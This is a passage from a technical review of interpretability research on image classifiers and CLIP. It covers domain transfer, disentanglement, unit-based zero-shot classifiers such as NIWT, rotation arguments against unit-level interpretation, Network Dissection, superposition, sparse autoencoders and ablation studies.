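Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of the DomainNet captions named the domain, as in "a doodle of a lion", so the model could match doodles to their captions partly by grouping all doodles together, away from other images of the same things. The doodles' embeddings did form a separate group. The researchers then trained a model on captions that said "image" or "picture" instead of naming the domain. This moved the doodles' embeddings among those of the other domains, but accuracy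 on the 15 test classes fell to 0.7%.

### Shared features, representations and circuits

To see what had changed inside the models, Kempf and colleagues compared how they process the same class in different domains. They began with the image embeddings, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each embedding $a$ as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions $d_j$:

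$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j \text{ equal to } 0$$

Each embedding had 1,024 values, and the autoencoder had 4,096 features, each with its own direction. For every class and domain, the researchers found which features were most often among the 20 strongest. They then measured how much these features overlapped between domains. For example, if two of the top five features for photographs of lions are also in the top five for sketches of lions, the overlap is 40%.

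In the models trained on CC12M, adding other domains increased this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. The high-diversity mixture with some images from the test domain increased it by 6.9 and 3.4 points. Both mixtures also improved accuracy over natural images alone, but the gains in accuracy did not closely follow the gains in overlap. On clip art, the mixture that included test-domain images had the higher accuracy, 48.7% against 46.1%, despite its slightly smaller gain in overlap. With so few models, the result shows only that more diverse training was associated with both more sharing and better transfer.

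For doodles, the embeddings could overlap with those of other domains without any transfer, so Kempf and colleagues turned to the layers before them. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a layer arranges the classes in two domains. If lions are close to tigers and far from pizzas in photographs, CKA is higher when the same is true in doodles. The formula works like a correlation:

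$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

$K$ lists the similarities between all pairs of classes in one domain, and $L$ does the same for the other. HSIC measures how closely two such lists vary together. Doodles had the lowest CKA with the other domains, and the gap was wider for the 15 test classes. As with k-means, rotating a layer's activations would not change the result, so CKA can't show whether two domains use the same units.

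The last comparison does concern single units. It looks for circuits, meaning sets of influential units and the connections between them, in four steps:

1. For each class in each domain, estimate how much the class's score would change if a unit's activation were set to zero.
2. Keep the most influential 10% of units in each layer.
3. For each of these, keep the connections from the three earlier units that influence it most.
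4. Compare the resulting circuits for the same class in two domains.

The quantity in the first step is the unit's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}_u = s_c(x \mid a_u = 0) - s_c(x)$$

where $a_u$ is the activation of unit $u$. Because ablating every unit separately would take too long, Kempf and colleagues estimated the effect from the slope of the score at ten points between zero and the unit's actual activation.

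They compared circuits with a measure called the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which ranges from 0 to 1. It gives credit for units that occur in both circuits, and more credit if the neighbouring units also match. The average similarity to other domains was:

| Domain | All classes | The 15 test classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.275 |
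| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Infographics | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Doodles | 0.218 | 0.211 |

The five domains other than doodles average 0.268. Kempf and colleagues conclude that transfer requires enough shared intermediate features and circuits. A separate circuit for doodles could work for the classes it was trained on, but it could not use what the rest of the network had learned about lions from photographs.

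### Whether sharing causes transfer

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured sharing without manipulating it. Doodles consist of a few lines, with no texture and little detail, which could cause both the low similarity and the failed transfer even if sharing had no effect on transfer. The evidence about circuits also comes from one model, in which transfer failed for one domain. The other five domains had training images of all the classes, so their scores cannot show whether more sharing goes with better transfer.

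Failure to recognise an image is unlikely to be the cause of the low similarity. If it were, the low similarity should disappear for doodles that the model recognises. But similarity was 0.218 for classes with doodles in the training data, where accuracy was 46.2%, and 0.211 for the 15 test classes, where accuracy was 0.7%. The circuits for doodles therefore differ from those for other images whether or not the model gets the answer right, so a circuit's similarity score cannot predict whether the model will succeed on a particular class.

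The caption experiment comes closest to manipulating sharing. Removing the domain names brought the final embeddings closer together but did not improve accuracy, so alignment in the last layer is not sufficient for transfer. To test the claim about earlier layers directly, researchers could add a training penalty that pushes those layers to respond alike to doodles and photographs of the 330 other classes, then measure accuracy on doodles of the 15 test classes. They could also take a model that does transfer to sketches and ablate the units that photographs and sketches share. The case for sharing would be much stronger if this reduced accuracy on new combinations more than ablating equally influential units that are not shared.

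### Removing near-copies and drawings from web data

CLIP models trained on web data do better on sketches than most of these small models. One trained on about 400 million image-text pairs reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was more accurate on sketches with close matches in its training data, which suggested that near-copies in that data might explain its success.

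Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by retraining CLIP on a filtered collection of about 200 million images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

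Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect, from the usual relationship between the two tests, that a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on sketches. Near-copies therefore account for roughly 5 points of the 36-point advantage over such a model.

However, the training set still contained sketches of other objects, as well as some sketches of the test classes that were not too similar to any test image. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in a filtered training set from the 2023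 study were renditions.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The results are averages over several test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong domain:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
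| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on random web images. It was at least as accurate on natural images, so it was not worse overall. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more photographs alone would close the gap.

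The 17.8% still represents some transfer, because guessing would score below 1% on most of these tests. Models with more photographs in their training data also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This suggests that CLIP learns reusable features from photographs but needs some drawings to connect them to a new style.

Even the score for training on natural images only may be slightly too high. The classifier that selected the training images had a precision of 98% on one set of labelled images and 95% on another, so between one and three million of the 57 million selected images may not be natural. The study by Kempf and colleagues has a similar problem, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images are renditions.

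Kempf and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed so high in the 2023 experiment because CLIP generalised compositionally, combining what it had learned from photographs of an object with what it had learned from sketches of other things. In their own experiment, accuracy on sketches was 36.9%, compared with 19.5% with natural images only, which shows that a model can do this to some extent. But the surviving sketches of the test classes are a simpler explanation for part of the 44.8%, and the two studies cannot separate these contributions.

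### One unit for each factor

Some researchers have tried to give networks this ability to recombine by making their representations disentangled, meaning that each factor that varies in the images, such as shape or position, has its own unit. A network with one unit for "square" and another for "right-hand side" could plausibly handle a square on the right even if it never trained on one.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with variational autoencoders. An encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent units, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from them. One of their two datasets, dSprites, contains simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The other, 3D Shapes, has coloured objects in a room. The researchers left out combinations of factors in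 three ways, shown here for dSprites:

| Test | Example of what is missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain rotations | all models succeeded |
| Recombination to range | all squares on the right-hand side | all models failed |
| Extrapolation | all shapes on the right-hand side | all models failed |

The first test divides each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and leaves out only one. A model can pass by blending very similar training images, without representing the factors separately. The second test removes about a sixth of all images, so the model has far fewer similar images to draw on. Extrapolation requires a position that the model has never encountered, which it cannot produce by recombining familiar values.

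Montero and colleagues varied how strongly training pushed models towards disentanglement. They measured the resulting disentanglement by predicting each factor from the latent units with a regression that favours using few of them. Disentanglement varied widely between models but affected only how they failed, not which tests they passed. When a test required a square on the right, less disentangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones produced the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

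None of these models disentangled the factors perfectly, which might have explained their failures. To test this, the researchers removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of each factor. This decoder had a lower overall error but still couldn't draw the missing combination. Its input was perfectly disentangled, so the failure must come from how it used that input.

A likely reason is that the decoder must learn separately how each factor affects each part of the image. If no square appeared on the right during training, the weights that control pixels on the right were never trained to draw a square's corners there. A separate unit for shape does not solve this, because the decoder would also have to learn that moving a shape leaves the shape unchanged.

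This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about zero-shot recognition, where a network has to identify the factors in an image but not draw them. An encoder might correctly output "square" and "right" for an image that the decoder cannot reproduce. The failure still shows that having one unit per factor is not enough to make the rest of a network combine those factors correctly.

### Later work on disentanglement

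*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) describes a broader test in which Schott and colleagues tried 17 learning approaches on several datasets. The models had moderate success on some artificial images but did much worse on more realistic ones. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) objects that the negative results on disentanglement came from variational autoencoders that represent each factor with a single number. It argues for using a vector instead, which would amount to a group of units.

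How a model uses disentangled inputs also matters when the task is recognition. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) replaced images of simulated environments with disentangled lists of factors and tested whether models could match these lists to descriptions with new combinations. A small CLIP-style model scored 68.8% in one environment and 57.9% in another, while the paper's proposed model scored 100% in both. Both models received disentangled inputs, so the inputs alone cannot explain the CLIP-style model's errors.

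More favourable evidence comes from *FlowComposer* (2026), which studies images with unseen pairs of a familiar attribute and a familiar object. Its baseline model has a component that separates visual features into an attribute branch and an object branch. Removing this component lowered overall scores on every dataset. Even with the component in place, each branch carried far more information about the other factor than expected by chance, so partial separation was enough to help. Removing the component also makes the model smaller, which could explain some of the drop in scores.

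*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls the link between disentanglement and generalisation an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes it as unclear. The second paper cites later work by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models failed when factors interacted.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives the structure a model's representation must have if the model perfectly identifies factors in combinations absent from training. Under the study's assumptions, each factor must contribute its own direction, and the directions for different factors must be at right angles.

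A layer can separate factors perfectly without having one unit for each. For example, a layer of two units could represent stripes by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and hooves by the direction (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, because 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. An animal with stripes but no hooves produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), which give a reading of 1 along the stripe direction and 0 along the hoof direction. Both units respond to both attributes, but the presence of stripes does not affect the reading for hooves.

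## Building unseen-class classifiers from units, and why success does not single units out

A layer can represent stripes and hooves distinctly even when every unit in it responds to both. A classifier for zebras could therefore use single units or directions that combine many of them. Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, start from single units. Units in image classifiers often respond to recognisable things, such as textures or parts of objects, and the researchers treat a layer as a dictionary of such concepts. Their method, Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT), predicts from a class's description which units should matter for it, then builds a classifier that relies on them.

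### From a description to a classifier

NIWT starts with a network trained on the seen classes and has three steps. The first measures how important each unit in a chosen layer is to each seen class. For channel $n$ of a convolutional layer and class $c$, the importance is the average slope of the class's score $s_c$ with respect to the channel's activations $a_p^n$ at the $P$ positions in the image:

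$$\alpha_c^n = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_p^n}$$

If a unit's importance is 0.5, raising its activation by 0.01 at one position raises the score by about 0.005 on average. The importances of all the units in the layer form a vector $\alpha_c$. Selvaraju and colleagues computed these vectors for 10,000 images of animals. The units' order of importance was similar for two images of the same class (an average rank correlation of 0.817) but not for images of different classes (0.076).

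The second step fits a linear map $M$ from the attribute list $k_c$ of each seen class to its importance vectors, by minimising

$$1 - \cos(Mk_c,\ \alpha_c) = 1 - \frac{(Mk_c)\cdot\alpha_c}{\lVert Mk_c\rVert\,\lVert\alpha_c\rVert}$$

The cosine compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. $M$ then predicts which units should matter for an unseen class from that class's attributes.

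In the third step, the network gains a new output for the unseen class, with a row of weights $w_c$ that starts at random values. For any image, these weights imply an importance vector $\hat\alpha_c$, and gradient descent adjusts them to bring that vector into line with the prediction:

$$1 - \cos(\hat\alpha_c,\ Mk_c) + \lambda\lVert w_c - \bar w\rVert$$

The last term keeps the new weights close to $\bar w$, the average of the seen classes' weights, so that seen and unseen classes have scores on similar scales. This step needs some images, but they don't have to show the unseen class. Selvaraju and colleagues used random ImageNet photographs. On the CUB bird dataset, these gave a harmonic mean $H$ of 37.0, images of seen classes gave 38.1, and even random noise gave 30.2.

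The third step recovered the seen animals' original classifier weights exactly when given their true importances. The second step is weaker, since predicted and actual importances had rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5 on held-out classes.

### Results on animals and birds

Selvaraju and colleagues tested NIWT on the splits of Xian and colleagues, allowing both seen and unseen classes as answers. They compared it with ALE and with Deep Embedding, which trains a network to match class descriptions to image features. They used ResNet-101 and VGG16, an older network with 16 layers. They trained only the final classifier on the seen classes in the "fixed" versions, and every layer in the "fine-tuned" versions. The table gives $H$, with attributes as the side information.

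| Network | Animals: ALE | Animals: Deep Embedding | Animals: NIWT | Birds: ALE | Birds: Deep Embedding | Birds: NIWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, fixed | 33.8 | 42.3 | 27.5 | 34.4 | 29.9 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-101, fine-tuned | 34.9 | 31.6 | 40.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 27.7 |
| VGG16, fixed | 29.5 | 42.6 | 36.1 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 26.7 |
| VGG16, fine-tuned | 28.5 | 38.2 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |

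With the fine-tuned VGG16, NIWT had the highest $H$ on both datasets, 48.1 and 37.0. But it came first in only three of the eight comparisons, and on birds its lead was one point. It lost to at least one baseline on every fixed network. The comparison favours the baselines, because Selvaraju and colleagues tuned the baselines' settings on the test set to show the best they could do. Tuning raised ALE's $H$ on animals from the published 23.9 to 33.8.

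Part of NIWT's advantage over ALE comes from a different balance between seen and unseen accuracy. With the fine-tuned ResNet-101, NIWT identified 42.3% of unseen animals and 38.8% of seen ones, compared with 22.7% and 75.1% for ALE. The regularisation strength $\lambda$ also shifts this balance. In one test on animals, raising $\lambda$ from zero to 0.00001 increased unseen accuracy from 33.9% to 41.3% and lowered seen accuracy by about 3 points. Adding a constant to the unseen scores, as Jiang and colleagues do, could have shifted ALE's balance the same way without changing any features.

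The choice of layer also mattered. On animals with VGG16, importances from the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, gave the 48.1. Earlier convolutional layers gave 39.3, 35.5, 23.8 and 20.8, from latest to earliest. The fully connected layer fc6 gave 40.2, and fc7, just before the output, gave only 1.

Selvaraju and colleagues expected fc7 to do badly because they think late layers merge the simpler concepts that a new class needs. They also say that a linear map may be too limited there. In fc7, a unit's importance to a class is its weight in that class's row, so the second step predicts the classifier weights directly from attributes. ALE does much the same with a linear map, probably from the same layer, and scored 28.5. The score of 1 for fc7 is therefore more likely due to how the map was fitted than to missing information in fc7.

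### Automatic names for units

Selvaraju and colleagues also fitted a map in the other direction, from importance vectors to attributes. To name a unit, they fed this map a vector with a 1 for that unit and 0 for the others, and took the attribute with the highest score. Earlier researchers had paid people to describe each unit, a process that has to be repeated for every new network.

The examples give mixed support for the unit names. For a correctly classified yellow-headed blackbird, the explanation included a yellow throat and black wings, and the most important units were active on the parts of the bird that matched their names. In some misclassified images, however, the activation covered a yellowish area instead of the named part. The main quantitative test evaluated explanations of whole predictions, which captured 83.9% of the attributes the birds had. Those explanations come from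 the full importance vector, so the figure doesn't show that individual units are named correctly.

The procedure also returns a name for any vector. A unit that doesn't respond to anything describable still gets the name of the highest-scoring attribute, and so would a random combination of units.

### Rotating a layer without changing its outputs

The deeper difficulty is that a network can have entirely different units and still produce the same zero-shot scores. Let $h$ be the activations in a layer, and let the next layer multiply them by a weight matrix $V$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and its transpose $Q^{\top}$ undoes the rotation. If we replace $h$ with $Qh$ and $V$ with $VQ^{\top}$, the next layer receives exactly what it received before:

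$$(VQ^{\top})(Qh) = Vh$$

All the later activations and outputs stay the same, so any zero-shot score computed from them does too. But the units in the rotated layer are now mixtures of the old ones.

Take a layer with one unit for stripes and one for hooves, and rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ -0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

A zebra classifier with weights (1, 1) in the original layer has weights (1.41, 0) in the rotated one.

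| Image | Stripe unit | Hoof unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 | Zebra score in either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

The classifier relies equally on the stripe unit and the hoof unit in the original network, but only on new unit 1 in the rotated network, and that unit responds as strongly to horses as to tigers. Stripes are still encoded along the direction (0.71, −0.71), but neither new unit is a stripe unit. The two networks would get the same scores on any set of test images.

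The same argument works for a whole network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) writes the part of the network after the layer as a function $g$ and defines $g'(r) = g(Q^{\top}r)$, which gives the same output for the rotated activations $r$ as $g$ gave for the originals. This covers cases where the next operation isn't a multiplication by weights. VGG16, for example, takes the maximum over small regions after conv5_3, so an extra step has to undo the rotation first.

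### Whether NIWT depends on the unit axes

A method that works with the importance of individual units might seem to escape this argument, but its importance scores rotate along with the layer. By the chain rule, the new importances are

$$\alpha_c' = Q\,\alpha_c$$

and averaging over positions doesn't alter this. If $M$ was a good map from attributes to the old importances, $QM$ is an equally good map to the new ones, because a rotation leaves cosines unchanged:

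$$\cos(QMk_c,\ Q\alpha_c) = \cos(Mk_c,\ \alpha_c)$$

Suppose the map predicts importances of (2, 1) for zebras when the actual ones are (1, 1). The cosine between them is 3 ÷ (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95. The rotation changes the prediction to (2.12, −0.71) and the actual importances to (1.41, 0), but the cosine is still 0.95.

In the third step, the new weights $w_c$ belong to the output layer. If the importances come from conv5_3, rotating that layer doesn't change $w_c$. The random starting weights, the regularisation term and the loss for any given $w_c$ are also unchanged, so the step ends with the same classifier. If the importances come from the layer just before the output, $w_c$ rotates too. The length of $w_c - \bar w$ stays the same, but the distribution of the starting weights may not rotate with the layer. Selvaraju and colleagues draw these weights from a normal distribution fitted to the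 seen classes' weights, which rotates with the layer if it includes the correlations between units, but not if it records only each unit's variance.

The way $M$ is fitted could also make the result depend on the unit axes. Ordinary gradient descent does not introduce this dependence, because rotating the starting point rotates the whole path, and a starting map of independent random values with equal variance is equally likely in any orientation. Adam, a common alternative, does introduce it, because it scales the update of each weight separately. Selvaraju and colleagues specify only "gradient descent".

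Their stopping rule depends on the axes because it uses rank correlation. For example, if the actual importances are (1, 0.9) and the predicted ones are (0.9, 1), the two vectors are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99, but their rank correlation is −1 because they rank the units in opposite orders. After the 45-degree rotation, they become (1.34, −0.07) and (1.34, 0.07), which rank the units in the same order, so the correlation is +1. Training on a rotated layer might therefore stop at a different point and give a slightly different $H$.

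These are side effects of how the training runs. The objective itself does not favour units over other directions. An $H$ of 48.1 is evidence that conv5_3 has directions that link attributes to classes, and that this link carries over to new animals. The score would be equally good evidence of this if those directions were spread over all the units.

The rotation also changes the names. Suppose the naming map reads stripes from the first original unit and hooves from the second. After the rotation, new unit 2 scores −0.71 for stripes and 0.71 for hooves, so it gets the name "hooves" even though it responds just as strongly to stripes, in the negative direction.

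### Why the unit axes could still be special

The rotation argument shows that accuracy is not enough to establish that the units are the right parts. They still could be, and there is good reason to think the unit axes differ from random directions.

Most networks apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Rotating before this function can give a different result from rotating after it. If two units have inputs of (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0), which the 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, −0.71). Rotating first gives (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later weights could recover the lost information. The rotation therefore has to come after the ReLU, which gives the layer negative activations that a ReLU could never output. The rotated network computes the same function as the original, but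 ordinary training would not produce it.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from others. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) give activation functions that act on each unit separately as the reason why any units are interpretable. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this with activation functions whose special axes differ from the unit axes. After training, activations lined up with the activation function's axes. They did not line up with a random set of axes or, except for one small peak, with the unit axes. The alignment evidently comes from the activation function, and activations normally align with units because that function is usually applied to each unit separately.

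This shows that training can align representations with units, but not that a particular unit stands for a nameable attribute. To show the latter, researchers have to compare units with other directions in the same layer.

### Network Dissection and random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate single units with those that most strongly activate random directions, in networks including one trained on handwritten digits. The two sets seemed equally meaningful, so the paper concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer.

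Top images are a lenient test, though. A trained layer gives similar activations to similar images, so the most extreme images along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Bau and colleagues therefore checked responses across a whole dataset, Broden, in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then measured how well the marked area $A$ matched the area $B$ labelled with a concept:

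$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score, the intersection over union, exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8 ÷ 192 ≈ 0.042.

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify scenes, then counted the distinct concepts that had detectors among the 256 units of its conv5 layer. When they applied a random rotation to the layer, the count fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased.

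In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Rotation reduced the number of concepts in both. They also showed that top images can be misleading. For the concept "head", the best rotated direction had consistent-looking top images, but over the whole dataset it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did.

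This is strong evidence against the 2013 conclusion, at least for these networks. But a random direction in a layer of 256 units mixes all of them, and units can outperform such a direction without being the best directions available. Bau and colleagues themselves note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

The experiment also shows that a layer can remain about as useful when its units are less interpretable. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of the scene network and retrained the upper ones, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, even though the rotated units matched far fewer concepts. Training with batch normalisation, which rescales activations, also seemed to reduce the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy stayed at about 50%.

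Texture labels need particular caution. In conv5 of the AlexNet trained on scenes, human raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels overall but only 39% of those for texture units. The raters accepted 96% of the descriptions that other people had written for those texture units, so the units had describable patterns that the automatic labels often missed. In an earlier layer, people described one unit as responding to windows, while its automatic label was "chequered". The label "stripe" could easily be ambiguous in the same way.

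### Units in other networks

If the unit axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately should not tend to develop matching units. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tested this by pairing the units of different image classifiers and measuring how similarly they respond. The match was better than chance and got worse as one network's layer was gradually rotated. This held for networks with different starting weights, architectures and training datasets. Training seems to arrive at some of the same axes repeatedly, whatever the units respond to.

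Results from language models are more mixed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models using 627 sentences. The study used some of the sentences to match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in another, then measured the correlation between the matched units on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the original units in all 12 pairs of models. On average, single units also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, better than rotated units did.

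De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. For every model and target, it beat the original units, usually by much more than the original units had beaten random rotations. The original units' advantage over random rotations grew from close to zero (0.003) before training to 0.014 by the end. They conclude that the axes are "partially canonical", and report that units in vision networks come much closer to the best rotation.

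The activations they studied come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No non-linear function acts on this total unit by unit, so any preference for units should be weak there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked at units immediately after such a function. They searched for the smallest set of units that preserved a model's preference for the right verb form, as in "the secretaries near the cars have", when all other units were held at their average values. About 200 units were almost enough. Sets chosen from the layer's outputs, which are weighted sums of the same activations, had to be about 100 times larger for similar performance.

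The outputs have fewer dimensions than the activations, so this is not a pure rotation experiment. Still, the two studies together suggest that units are most informative right after the function that singles them out. Most tests on image classifiers use activations from that point.

### More features than units

Even in a privileged basis, a network cannot give every attribute its own unit if it represents more attributes than it has units, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a layer of two units. The three directions lie 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. But if all three are equally present, their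 contributions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as if none were present. The scheme works as long as few features occur together.

Superposition would produce polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. The 45-degree rotation also produces them, even with only two features in two units. That layer can be rotated back until each feature has its own axis, but no rotation can give three superposed features separate axes in two dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that polysemantic units do not by themselves show superposition. Shi and colleagues find that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in trained networks.

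Directions in activation space may be easier to interpret than single units. Klindt and colleagues grouped the activations of a 256-unit ResNet-50 layer into 256 clusters with k-means and used the cluster centres as directions. They scored each direction by how similar its top five images look, and the cluster directions scored higher than the units. Part of this advantage is expected, because k-means groups images with similar activations and the score is higher for similar images. The score also agreed only moderately with human judgements.

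Sparse autoencoders, which Kempf and colleagues used to analyse CLIP, are now the most common way to find such directions. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated images for 100 random units of a vision model and 100 random sparse-autoencoder features, then had a model rate how clearly each set showed a single concept. The units averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a success rate of 28%, which the paper gives as a reason to study the autoencoder features instead.

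In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show why such scores need a control. They trained some sparse autoencoders on language models in the usual way and others with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored about as well as the normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour.

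Training still had considerable room to improve the features in one of the restricted versions. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can meet that limit and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at right angles to its start, and in a layer with thousands of dimensions, almost every target is nearly at right angles to a random direction. But a separate test with artificial data supports the warning. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. High scores on such tests therefore don't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, just as a high $H$ doesn't establish that NIWT has found the right units.

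### Controls that could tell units from other directions

The simplest control for NIWT would be to run it on several random rotations of the same layer. The argument above predicts nearly the same $H$ each time. A clear drop in $H$ would mean that the unit axes matter to the procedure, perhaps through the optimiser or the stopping rule.

Unit names need a different test, because the procedure names every direction. A researcher could name the original units and an equal number of random directions in the same way, then check the names on birds that were not used to fit the naming map. CUB records attributes for each image, so the researcher could measure how well a unit called "yellow throat" separates birds with yellow throats from those without. If random directions did as well under their own names, we would learn little about the units from their names. A linear probe for each attribute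 would show how much better the best direction could do. The researcher should also repeat the procedure on an untrained network, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated interpretability scores can be similar for trained and randomised language models.

Accuracy can also be informative if the method is limited to a few units. For each unseen class, one could keep the ten largest predicted importances, set the rest to zero, and restrict the classifier to those ten units, then repeat this in rotated versions of the layer. If attributes line up with units, the original layer should give higher accuracy. The comparison needs many classes and many rotations, because a rotated layer can do better on a single class by chance, as in the two-unit example, where the zebra classifier needs both original units but only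 one rotated unit.

The zero-shot test by Ozeki and Okatani depends on the choice of axes, because it finds the closest response separately for each unit before adding up the differences. Repeating the test on a rotated fc7 layer would show whether their 62.40% result depends at all on the original units, but not which of those units matter.

All of these controls start from an already trained network. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes a way to intervene during training, by adding an objective that either increases or decreases the match between an image classifier's units and those of a reference network. Comparing the two kinds of network on unseen classes would show whether alignment with particular axes helps transfer, provided that both were equally accurate on the seen classes.

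## Removing units from image classifiers

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a unit responds to by setting the unit's activation to zero, which is called ablation. How much they learn depends on which other units they remove for comparison and whether they measure accuracy for each class or for all classes together.

### Attribute-centric nodes

In *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (2015), Escorcia and colleagues searched for attribute units and removed them. They took AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ran it on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with yes-or-no labels for 25 attributes, including "striped", "furry" and "blue". For each photograph they recorded about 660,000 activations, one for every position of every channel in the five convolutional layers and one for every unit in the three fully connected layers. They call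 each of these a node, so a single convolutional channel counts as hundreds or thousands of nodes.

For each attribute $j$, they fitted a weight for every node by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{9600} (w_j \cdot x_i - l_{ij})^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu$$

where $x_i$ lists the activations for photograph $i$, and $l_{ij}$ is 1 if the photograph has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute weights, which forces most of them to exactly zero. The nodes that keep a non-zero weight are the attribute-centric nodes.

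The first test scored the regression on the photographs used to fit it. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher value than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. With $\mu$ = 10, which selects about 3,000 nodes, the average AUC was 51%, barely better than chance, though Escorcia and colleagues call it "quite high". The AUC levelled off near 100% at about $\mu$ = 200, when each attribute had 1.2% of the nodes, or about 7,900. With that many nodes to fit 9,600 labels, a regression could fit shuffled labels fairly well too.

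A later test in the paper does use held-out images. Escorcia and colleagues fitted the weights on three fifths of the photographs, chose $\mu$ on another fifth and scored the remaining fifth, averaging over 15 splits. They also trained linear classifiers on single layers:

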